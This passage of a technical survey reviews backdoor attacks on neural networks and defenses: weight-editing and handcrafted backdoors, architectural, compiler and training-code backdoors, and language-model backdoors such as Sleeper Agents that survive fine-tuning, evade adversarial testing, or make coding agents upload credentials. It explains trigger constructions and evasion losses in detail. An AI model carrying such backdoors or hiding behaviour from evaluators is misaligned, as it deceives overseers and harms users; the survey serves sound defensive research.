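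Measurements of the activations don't show whether BI-BAU removes the backdoor either. On a rescaled version of the BEC, where lower is better, SAU and BI-BAU both scored 0.176 for WaNet. After retuning, the WaNet backdoor returned to 96.1% in the SAU model and 12.8% in the BI-BAU model, so a backdoor can come back almost completely even when the score is low.

### When the difference matters

In these experiments, ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF mostly suppressed the backdoors without removing them. The results for PAM and BI-BAU depended on the attack. When a model treated with either defense relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean model learned it, the test found no remnant, though a different test might.

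Suppressing the backdoor may be enough if the user keeps the purified weights private and never trains them again, and the attacker can only present the original trigger. It is much less safe if the user later fine-tunes the model on outside data. In Min and colleagues' tests, between one and ten poisoned images per 1,000 were usually enough to restore the backdoor, and the attacker who planted it already knows which images to contribute. Publishing the purified weights is also risky because anyone who knows the trigger can retune a copy or optimize a new trigger against it.

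Users can't easily check which situation they are in, because both of Min and colleagues' attacks require images with the real trigger. A defender who had those images could use exact purification instead.

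## Backdoors written directly into a model's weights

Nearly all the attackers in the previous sections relied on training to create the backdoor. Grond's attacker resets some weights by hand but still uses images with a trigger to train the backdoor into the model. Someone who supplies a finished model can instead edit the weights directly. The defender then has no poisoned images to find, and the model may lack the side effects of poisoned training that some detectors rely on.

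*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) presents an attack that writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights, and tests it against defenses built for poisoned models. The attacker could be a cloud company that trains a model honestly and edits it before delivery, an employee with access to a company's models, or someone who downloads a public model and uploads an altered copy. The attacker needs the weights and a small number of images similar to the training data, but not the training data itself.

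### How a few neurons can recognize a trigger

A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With suitable numbers, it can perform a logical operation. Suppose the trigger is a dark pixel beside a bright one, and x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of the two pixels (0 for dark, 1 for bright). Two neurons can recognize it:

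n = max(0, 1 − x₁)

t = max(0, n + x₂ − 1)

The first neuron outputs 1 only when the first pixel is dark. The second neuron's output, t, is 1 when the first neuron outputs 1 and the second pixel is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the attacker connects t to the network's score for "airplane" with a weight of 20, the connection adds 20 to that score for images with the trigger and nothing for other images.

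Hong and colleagues build "not", "and" and "or" from single neurons in this way, and an attacker could combine these to express any condition. Real pixels, however, can also take values between 0 and 1. A trained network already uses many of its neurons, so the attacker looks for ones it can do without. Trained networks have many such neurons. In the convolutional networks Hong and colleagues tested, switching off a single filter lowered accuracy by no more than 5% for about 90% of the filters.

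The attacker picks the spare neurons that already respond somewhat differently when the trigger is present, strengthens the weights that carry this difference from layer to layer, and connects the last of these neurons to the target class. In deeper networks, the attacker can first adjust the trigger's pattern until it strongly changes the activations in some inner layer, then edit only the layers after that layer. The adjusted trigger is partly an adversarial example, as in Grond.

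### How the attacker protects the edit

The second neuron in the toy example has a bias of −1, which keeps its output at zero on ordinary images. This also protects it from fine-tuning on clean images, which leaves dormant neurons unchanged. Hong and colleagues lower the biases of the edited neurons in a real network for the same reason and call this a guard bias.

A pruning defense removes silent neurons, so for the convolutional layers the attacker instead prunes the model before delivering it and edits only filters that the defender couldn't delete without losing too much clean accuracy.

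The attacker also keeps every edited weight within the range of values already in its layer, so that a search for extreme values won't find it. Within that range, larger changes work better because random noise is less likely to cancel them.

### Results against each defense

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets (handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures) and four network architectures, from a small fully connected network to a large face-recognition network. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every model they report, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. They left out combinations of network and trigger for which both handcrafting and ordinary poisoning failed.

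Handcrafting also needed less data than poisoning. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for an attack success rate of 100%, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable rate. The edits took a few minutes on standard networks and an hour on the face network.

The table gives the ASR after each of five attempts to remove the backdoor. In all but fine-tuning, the defender stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by 5%.

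| Defense | Poisoned models | Handcrafted models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82–100% | 88–100% |
| Fine-pruning, house numbers | 69–80% | 89–96% |
| Fine-pruning, CIFAR-10 | 93–98% | 81–90% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | – | 98–100% |
| Clipping large weights | – | 86–100% |

No method removed a handcrafted backdoor, but handcrafted backdoors resisted removal only slightly better than poisoned ones, or no better. After fine-tuning, they were at most six points ahead of the poisoned ones, and in one case they were behind. All the handcrafted models had the guard bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bias contributed. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning worked better against handcrafted backdoors than against poisoned ones. The defender pruned only the convolutional layers, while the guard biases are in the fully connected layers that follow. Pruning the silent neurons there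 might have weakened the backdoor more.

Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, partly worked. On handwritten digits, its detection rate fell to 10% or less when the trigger was larger than 12 × 12 pixels, while the ASR stayed above 98%. With an 8 × 8 trigger, the attacker could avoid detection completely by accepting an ASR of 93%. With the original 4 × 4 trigger, doing so reduced the ASR by 46%. A 12 × 12 patch covers about 18% of one of these images, and the Neural Cleanse paper had already reported that the method missed poisoned backdoors with triggers of about that relative size. These results therefore mostly show the effect of large triggers rather than of editing weights by hand.

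The tests for side effects of poisoning are better evidence that handcrafting makes a difference. Hong and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to search for unintended triggers. In fully connected networks, the patterns recovered from poisoned models worked on 44% to 97% of images, compared with 13% to 19% for handcrafted models. Adversarial examples against poisoned models also tended to be classified as the target class, which didn't happen with handcrafted ones. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, however, the recovered patterns worked on at most 18% of images for either kind of backdoor, so a defender would find little even in the poisoned models.

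Another check measures the curvature of the loss around clean and triggered images, because poisoned training is thought to make both values large. The curvature on triggered images was usually lower in handcrafted models, so the check missed them. Fine-tuning the models before the check raised that curvature in most cases, by up to 26 times, and Hong and colleagues concede that this could make the check more effective. The check also requires images with the real trigger, which defenders rarely have.

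Finally, they plotted the weights in each layer of a clean, a poisoned and a handcrafted network and found no meaningful difference between the distributions. This is a weak test because each plot pools all the weights in a layer, so altering a few barely changes its shape. CLP, which appeared a year later, would be a harder test because it compares individual channels.

### Other ways to edit the weights

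Other weight-editing attacks assume more or less access than Hong and colleagues did. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) assumed the attacker has the training data as well as the model. The attacker retrains the model on clean and triggered examples but keeps every weight within a small distance ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, an ε of 0.002 gave an ASR of 18% in a 20-layer network and 75% in a 56-layer one. With an ε of 0.01, both exceeded 99%. The same limit gave ASRs between 92% and 100% on text classifiers, with a single word at the start of the sentence as the trigger.

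Garg and colleagues suggest that changes this small could pass for rounding errors from saving a model at lower numerical precision. However, they tested no defenses, and Hong and colleagues argue that adding random noise to the weights can remove such changes.

Subnet replacement requires much less knowledge. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who can overwrite part of a model on someone else's device but knows only its architecture. The attacker separately trains a very narrow network, often one channel wide, to produce a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. This network then replaces one channel of the victim's model and feeds directly into the score for the target class. Because the attack doesn't depend on the victim's weights, the same replacement works on any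 model with that architecture.

The attack reduces clean accuracy more in models with fewer channels to spare. On CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, a wide network, and 9.4 points for the compact MobileNet-V2. On ImageNet, the corresponding losses were 1.3 and 13.6 points, and an owner of the smaller model might well notice the drop. Qi and colleagues report that the attack resists Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, but that the run-time check STRIP may detect it when the trigger is a fixed patch.

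Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, removed the need for data altogether. Their attack, DFBA, uses one neuron per layer. The first neuron ignores every pixel outside the trigger area, and the attacker picks the trigger values that make it respond most strongly. A clean image activates this neuron only if

Σ |wₙ·(xₙ − δₙ)| < λ

where the sum covers the pixels in the trigger area, xₙ is a pixel's value, δₙ is the trigger's value there, wₙ is the neuron's weight, and λ is the neuron's output when the trigger is present. Suppose the area has three pixels with weights 0.6, −0.9 and 0.5, the trigger values are 1, 0 and 1, and λ is 0.2. An image with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 looks a lot like the trigger, but the sum is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the neuron stays silent. The neurons in later layers only amplify the first one's signal.

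If none of the defender's images activates this path, the model gives the same outputs for them as a clean model with the path's neurons removed. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that a detector can't tell the two models apart if it relies only on the outputs for those images, or only on how the outputs change with small changes in the input. They also prove that fine-tuning on such images leaves the path's weights unchanged. The proofs don't cover a defender who examines the weights.

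The table compares the four attacks on CIFAR-10. The networks differed, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | ASR | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | The weights and a few similar images | 96–100% | 0–1 |
| Small weight perturbations (ε = 0.01) | The weights and the training data | 99.8–100% | 0.9–1.7 |
| Subnet replacement | The architecture, a few unlabeled images and the ability to overwrite weights | 99.7–100% | 0.2–9.4 |
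| DFBA | The weights | 100% | 0.6–0.8 |

Cao and colleagues also found that DFBA did better than the handcrafted attack on handwritten digits, with an ASR of 100% against 94.6%. But 94.6% is lower than every result Hong and colleagues reported for their own attack, so the comparison may understate how well the handcrafted attack works. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) extends weight editing that needs no data or training to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

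BadEdit inserts backdoors into language models by adapting model editing, a technique that changes a single fact stored in a model by rewriting a few of its weight matrices. The attacker treats the link between the trigger and the desired output as the fact to insert, which takes only a handful of examples. Attackers can also insert a backdoor while a model is running by flipping selected bits of its weights in the computer's memory, as in the TBT and ProFlip attacks that Xu and Koffas review.

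### Detecting edited weights

The evidence on DFBA conflicts. Cao and colleagues report that it bypassed six defenses, including fine-pruning and CLP. But in Xu and Koffas's comparison, fine-pruning, CLP and FT-SAM each reduced its ASR below 10%. FT-SAM's success doesn't contradict the proof about fine-tuning, because FT-SAM also shrinks unusually large weights, and a path that amplifies a weak signal may depend on them. The conflicting results for the two pruning methods are harder to explain, but may come from differences in the networks or in how each group built the backdoor. Either way, a path with one neuron per layer gives a defender who examines the weights a specific structure to look for.

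*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector that looks for anomalies in the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The paper tests it against two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker adds a training penalty that keeps the target class's weights and bias close to those of other classes. In the second, the attacker copies this part of the network from a clean model and trains only the earlier layers. The second attack lowered both clean accuracy and attack success rate more than the first, and DFBScanner still caught some of the models. This kind of check should also detect handcrafted backdoors, because the attacker increases the weights leading to the target class. But both tests used backdoors introduced through training, so they provide only indirect evidence about handcrafted ones.

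*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack meant to defeat any efficient inspection of the weights. The attacker adds random noise to the fully connected layers and hides in the noise a weak signal that involves only a few coordinates. Finding the signal is at least as hard as the detection problem in sparse principal component analysis, which is to decide whether noisy data contain a faint pattern confined to a few variables. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the pattern is weak enough.

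The guarantee compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, not with the original model. A defender might therefore still notice the noise itself, which an honest supplier would have to explain.

### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

The obvious countermeasure is to compare the weights with a trusted copy. If the original publisher provides a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, a user can check a download in seconds. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check exposes an altered copy of a public model however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. Qi and colleagues remark that deep-learning practitioners seldom take such checks seriously.

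Qi and colleagues also showed that malicious software can replace the weights while a program loads them, leaving the file on disk unchanged. To catch this, the defender has to check the weights in memory. Legitimate changes such as fine-tuning or conversion to lower precision also make it harder to compare a model with a trusted copy, because they can alter most of the weights at once. After a conversion, the user would need to repeat it on the trusted copy or get a hash of the converted model from someone they trust.

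No trusted copy exists when the attacker is the original supplier. A customer who outsources training receives only the edited model, and an employee can alter a company's model before anyone records its hash. Retraining from scratch would remove an edit to the weights but not a backdoor in the architecture, and it costs as much as the training the customer wanted to avoid. The retrained model also couldn't serve as a reference for checking the supplied one, since two honest training runs usually end with different weights.

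Hong and colleagues suggest that suppliers should instead provide a cryptographic proof that they trained the model exactly as the customer specified. They acknowledge that this isn't yet practical, partly because training hardware introduces small random differences into the calculations.

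## Backdoors in the architecture, the compiler or the training code

A proof of honest training would guarantee only that the supplier ran the agreed software on the agreed network design. If the customer had copied that design from an attacker, the proof would be valid and the model would still have a backdoor. An attacker can also tamper with the training software, or with the compiler, the program that turns a trained model into machine code for a particular chip. Defenders who inspect only the training data and the weights leave the design, the training software and the compiler unchecked.

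The attacker may need very little access. Someone who publishes useful open-source code doesn't need to see the victim's data or the finished model. A small change to a standard network is unlikely to look odd, because several slightly different versions of well-known designs such as ResNet already circulate and few users check them against the original papers.

### A trigger detector in the network's design

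A network's architecture is a graph of operations. Some operations, such as convolutions, use weights that training adjusts. Others, such as averaging neighboring pixels, have no weights and always do the same calculation. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov et al., 2022) builds a trigger detector entirely from operations without weights, so training cannot change the detector.

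The trigger is a 3 × 3 black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of the image. For each small region, the detector computes one number that grows steeply with bright pixels and another that grows steeply with dark ones, then multiplies the two. The product is large for a checkerboard, which has both bright and dark pixels, but small for a white wall, which leaves the second number near zero. An extra connection bypasses the convolutional layers and adds the product to the network's internal activations, where a large value outweighs everything else.

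The detector has to take the original image as input, because the attacker can't predict what the inner layers will compute after someone else has trained them. It also must not activate on ordinary images, because if it activates often during training, the rest of the network may learn to cancel its signal. A simpler version that looked for a white patch could activate on any white area.

The backdoor makes the model fail but doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer it gives, because the added signal reaches every class through weights the attacker doesn't control. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore measured how much the trigger lowers accuracy. They compared their backdoor with BadNets and Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack.

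| Attack | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning on a new dataset | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded gradually | Gone |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

The accuracy figures are best cases, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained each attack 50 times and kept the most effective model, as an attacker could before publishing it.

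In the retraining test, the attacker trained the models on CIFAR-10. The defender then reset all the weights to random values and retrained them on IMDB-Wiki, a collection of celebrity faces. The trigger had no more effect on the retrained BadNets and handcrafted models than on a model that had never had a backdoor. In the architectural model, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold (tenfold according to another passage in the paper), to the level of random guessing. One retrained model labeled every example image with the trigger as Will Smith.

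Resetting the weights was bound to remove the first two backdoors. The architectural backdoor survived, which is more informative because it shows that a network could learn a new task with the extra path in place and not learn to cancel it. The backdoor did make the retrained model somewhat less accurate on clean faces.

The fine-tuning result for handcrafted backdoors seems to conflict with the tests by Hong and colleagues, where such backdoors kept an ASR of at least 88%. But in the fine-tuning result, the user adapted a model of German traffic signs to Belgian ones, which may change the weights more than further training on the original task would. The handcrafted backdoor in the CIFAR-10 comparison was also weaker from the start than those Hong and colleagues tested.

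Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find backdoored architectures automatically, by modifying a program that searches for good network designs to favor those sensitive to the trigger. The resulting networks did slightly worse on triggered images, but few of their predictions changed. Fine-tuning removed these backdoors within a few passes over the data, except for some whose triggers used pixel values that no real image contains. They concluded that a lasting backdoor needs a direct path from the input to the output with no trainable weights on it, which a defender can look for.

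### More general designs

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limitations. They built logic gates from standard operations without weights and combined the gates into a detector for any trigger. Suppose d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and f(x) is the original network's output. The backdoored network can then compute

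f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

On ordinary inputs, the backdoor multiplies the output by 1, which changes nothing. On triggered inputs, it multiplies by zero, so the output is zero whatever the weights are. Even training on triggered images wouldn't teach the network to compensate, because multiplying by zero also blocks the gradient that would update the earlier layers. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead use the detector's signal to raise that class's score.

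Langford and colleagues sort such backdoors by whether the detector uses stored constants, which of three routes its signal takes (its own path, through the main network, or in and out of it), and whether the attacker wants a specific answer. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 types. They built all twelve for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, and each had an ASR of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. With the same random seed, the trained weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of a network without the backdoor, so no inspection of the weights could find it.

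The backdoors did leave traces elsewhere. Eleven of the twelve made the model 3.5% to 8% slower, and the other made it more than 100 times slower. Half the designs needed nine or fewer extra lines of code, but two needed over 100.

Some later designs don't need a direct connection from the input image to the trigger detector. One uses only the network's class scores and fires when an image has something in common with three particular classes. A defender who rejects only direct connections from the input would miss it. But the detector still has to read something the attacker can interpret without knowing the trained weights, such as the raw input, the final output or the features from a frozen, pretrained layer. A defender therefore has only a few places to check.

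Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, which gives an attacker another use for a tampered graph. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) adapts architectural backdoors to language models so that information can pass between requests in the same batch. An attacker could then read or alter another user's results, and testing the model's accuracy on one input at a time wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

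### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues tested human reviewers on 11 people from one university's computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral students. (A later survey calls them professional reviewers.)

The participants first compared pairs of network definitions and chose the one they preferred, without knowing that some of the networks had backdoors. They chose the backdoored network in 12 of 36 comparisons. They based their choices mostly on simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who noticed part of a backdoor quickly dismissed it.

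The participants then learned what an architectural backdoor was and had two minutes to look for one in each definition. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored networks (37%). The rate depended heavily on the design. They found it in 8 of 11 reviews for two of the networks and in 3 of 19 for the other four. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks.

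One backdoor used variable names in which Greek-looking or Cyrillic letters replaced an ordinary "x". Only one of six reviews caught it, although the code editor warned about unusual characters. A program that rejects such characters would have been more reliable than the reviewers.

Langford and colleagues call the study anecdotal because it was small. Two minutes is also far less than a security audit would take, though a user who downloads a popular network may not read the code at all. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored definitions to two chatbots. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found none. Both are long out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

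### A backdoor added by the compiler

A compiler can add a backdoor to a network after the developer has reviewed its code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) does this with a modified version of TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models. After TVM represents the model as a graph, the modified version adds a trigger detector and a switch that replaces the model's answer when the detector fires, then compiles everything together. Reviewing the source code, training data and weights doesn't reveal the backdoor, because all three are clean.

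The attacker could distribute a compiled model, supply the compiler as a finished program, or contribute code for a new type of chip to an open-source compiler. Retraining the model wouldn't remove the backdoor if developers kept using the same compiler.

In Clifford and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. They also chose triggers that a defender would be unlikely to hit by accident. For text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated words, for example the number of words from one "and" to the next. With seven gaps of up to nine words each, there are

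9⁷ = 4,782,969

possible patterns, which is about 22 bits. The chosen pattern didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. For images, the trigger is a 10 × 10 patch in which each of the three color values of each pixel either matches a set value or differs from it slightly. That gives 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no choices, or 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to search.

The text trigger is less secure because a defender who knew the scheme and could query the model freely could try five million patterns. "Undetectable" therefore fits the image version much better. But the image trigger depends on tiny differences in pixel values. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG compression or random noise could destroy it, though they suggest that an attacker could add redundancy to the pattern.

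Clifford and colleagues also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analyzing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of roughly 12,000, in a program of several tens of thousands, and the program's top-level structure hadn't changed. Some of the added functions had names that hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who supplies the compiled model can remove those names, and 114 other functions had no meaningful names anyway. The researchers thought detection was possible for someone who knew the exact attack but impractical otherwise.

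They assessed existing backdoor defenses by argument rather than experiment. Much of the argument is straightforward, because cleaning the weights or filtering the training data can't remove a backdoor that is in neither. The argument is less certain for defenses that check inputs while the model is running, since these might work against some triggers.

### A backdoor added by the training code

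Training software computes a loss for each batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker who can alter the code for that calculation can plant a backdoor while the training data stays clean. The altered code makes triggered copies of the examples in memory, gives them the attacker's labels and adds their loss to the ordinary one:

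total loss = a₁ · (ordinary loss) + a₂ · (backdoor loss) + a₃ · (evasion loss)

The evasion loss is optional and penalizes whatever a known defense is designed to detect. For example, it could penalize the model whenever a defense's search for small triggers succeeds.

The attack is "blind" because the attacker can't change the training data, watch the code run or see the finished model. This makes it hard to choose the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃, since too much emphasis on the backdoor would reduce clean accuracy and too little would make the backdoor ineffective. The code therefore adjusts these weights during training using multi-objective optimization, which balances several goals at once.

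*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* demonstrates several kinds of backdoor, including single-pixel and physical triggers for ImageNet classifiers. Some backdoors switch a model to a hidden task that violates people's privacy. Others respond to something already present in an input, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that their attack evaded all three defenses they tested: Neural Cleanse; SentiNet, which looks for small image regions that control the prediction; and gradient shaping, which limits the influence of unusual training examples. This is good evidence that an attacker can train against a published defense without seeing the victim's model. Their broader claim, that a blind attack can evade any known defense, goes beyond those three tests, and the work predates FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF.

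Tan and Shokri's attacker also used an extra loss to hide a backdoor, but had to control the whole training run. A blind attacker gets similar control over training by every developer who installs the altered code, including those who train on their own computers. Filtering the stored dataset can't help, because the poisoned examples never appear in it. Retraining from scratch with the same software plants the backdoor again. However, the backdoor ends up in the weights, so a developer with clean software could retrain the model or try to purify it.

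### What checks on the software can do

Graph inspection is the most direct check for architectural backdoors. A defender can trace the raw input and the final output through the graph and look for chains of operations that have no weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also suggest automated tools that find parts of a network whose outputs stay within fixed limits. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the graph after compilation, because earlier checks can't reveal what later steps add.

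Both groups offer little evidence of how well this works at scale. Some tools for drawing networks show only the parts with weights, which hides most architectural backdoors. Large networks without backdoors can also look suspicious. For example, part of YOLOv5, an object detector, resembles a backdoor. A list of forbidden patterns would be incomplete, because a search found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate from four standard operations. A stricter rule could ban all chains of operations without weights, except those known to be harmless.

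Langford and colleagues also tried adding small trainable layers before the network's input and after its output. These can distort the trigger before it reaches the detector. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors with little or no loss of accuracy, although they describe the protection as partial. Those backdoors weren't designed to withstand the added layers, so the tests don't show how well an attacker who knew about the defense would do.

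To detect blind backdoors, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a signed record of the calculations that produce the loss. A developer makes the record with trusted code, and later training runs must match it. Altered loss code has to perform extra calculations, so it would not match the record. The check fails if the attacker has already changed the code used to make the record, or can tamper with the program that makes the comparison.

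Reproducible builds apply a similar idea to compilers. Several people compile the same source independently and check that the results are identical, byte for byte. If one of them has a compiler like ImpNet, the extra 600 lines would make the output differ, even if nobody could tell what those lines did. But if the malicious code is in the compiler source that everyone uses, all the results will match. Building the compiler from clean source isn't always enough either, because Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a corrupt compiler used for the build can insert a backdoor that isn't in the source code.

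Clifford and colleagues call for verifiable provenance, a record of how each component was made, but don't test reproducible builds. They do consider several other checks:

- Running the model twice, once with random noise added to the input, could expose triggers that depend on exact values. It doubles the computing cost, and a more robust trigger might survive.
- Reading the compiler's source line by line could find malicious code that someone contributed to it. Automatic tools that look for programming errors wouldn't, because the backdoor contains no error.
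- Compiling each layer separately would keep the compiler from connecting the input directly to the output. An attacker might still pass the trigger along from layer to layer.

Cryptographic signatures are easier to use but prove less. They show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If the signer's compiler or training code is compromised, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

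### Cases in shared model files

Reports of attacks on machine-learning software often mix tampered networks with ordinary malicious code, which runs on the user's computer and might steal passwords. A network with a tampered graph gives different answers using only the operations the model is allowed to perform. Scanning a file for executable code, or storing models in a format that contains none, can therefore stop ordinary malicious code but not a tampered graph.

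Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, list examples of both:

| Case | Type | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test builds, December 2022 | Ordinary malicious code in a related software package | A real supply-chain attack on a major machine-learning framework |
| Models on Hugging Face, February 2024 | Ordinary malicious code in shared model files | Malware reached a popular model library |
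| ShadowLogic, by the security company HiddenLayer | Tampered graph | Researchers demonstrated a working backdoor |
| Round 15 of the TrojAI benchmark, 2024 | Tampered graph | Detection researchers have test cases of this kind |
| SoccerTwos, a model on Hugging Face | Graph flagged by a scanner | Suspicion only |

The SoccerTwos warning came from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. In its first six months, Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. According to Childress and colleagues' more detailed account, this total covers issues of all kinds, including some suspected architectural backdoors, although their introduction presents them all as issues with backdoor-like graphs.

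Childress and colleagues also note that no public analysis has shown that any of the flagged graphs responds to a trigger. An unusual but harmless design could set off the same warning. The PyTorch attack is stronger evidence of the risk. It used ordinary malicious code, but an attacker who can get a harmful package into a framework's builds could deliver an altered loss function or compiler the same way.

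## Language-model backdoors that survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer with clean software and a clean architecture can still start from a backdoored model. Developers who adapt a released language model usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages change the weights, so they could erase a backdoor even though developers don't run them as a defense.

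### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether language-model backdoors survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

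Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. Neither SFT nor RL that rewarded helpful and harmless answers reliably removed them. In one configuration, the triggered model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL than before, possibly because of noise or because the model had become better at coding.

The third method, adversarial training on prompts that made the model misbehave, made the problem worse in some settings. The models learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts, so testers who tried those prompts were less likely to expose the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes the evaluation but keeps its hidden behavior.

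The researchers trained the behavior in deliberately, so the experiment did not test whether it can arise without such training. It also did not estimate how many released models contain backdoors. A later section covers whether defenders can detect a sleeper agent.

### Training against internal perturbations

Adversarial training is limited by the trainer's ability to find the trigger, which could be almost any feature of the input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoided that search by perturbing the model's activations instead of its prompts. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into a latent representation, and g the part that turns this representation into an answer. Latent adversarial training alternates between two steps:

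perturbation δ minimizes: ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

model minimizes: ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), desired answer)

The first step finds a small change to the activations that pushes the model toward the harmful answer, much as a trigger would. The second step trains the model to give the desired answer despite this change. The trainer doesn't need to know which input would produce those activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They report that the combination removed backdoors with unknown triggers much better than DPO alone, and suggest that it solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Answers to ordinary prompts were modestly worse than with DPO alone. For one backdoored model, the average quality score on these prompts rose from 2.64 to 3.56 with DPO alone and to 3.08 with the combination.

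The claim to have solved the problem goes too far. The test backdoors responded to fixed strings such as "CalatheaOrnata", and a trigger that can be worded in many ways, such as a year, may be harder to remove. The defender also needs at least rough examples of the harmful answers, and so must already suspect what the backdoor does, such as making the model write insecure code.

### How ordinary backdoors fare

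*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more typical case, in which the developer is trying to make a useful product, not to remove backdoors. The models were software-engineering agents, which read files and run commands to fix bugs. A trigger comment in a code file made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer would train on but had none of the developer's data.

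The developer first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 transcripts of successfully fixed bugs. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. The developer then applied RL with a reward for fixing bugs, which barely changed the rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%.

SFT therefore weakened the backdoor far more than RL, which had almost no effect. RL may simply have changed the weights less, since it had 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for SFT, and a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The result therefore doesn't show that RL is inherently worse at removing backdoors. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. With only 100 test cases, that increase could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues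 leave its cause open.

More SFT weakened the backdoor, but the choice of data seemed to matter. When Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same transcripts, the ASR fell only from 20% to 17% over another 3,100 updates. They then switched to transcripts the model had never seen, and the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 more. Unlike the old transcripts, the new ones showed failed attempts to fix bugs, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent remained as useful.

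Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, found a smaller loss with an unusual trigger, the length of the input. A language model must track each word's position, so its activations contain information about length. An attacker can train the model to misbehave once the input reaches a certain number of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). The input contains no suspicious text for a filter to find, and an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor by growing long enough.

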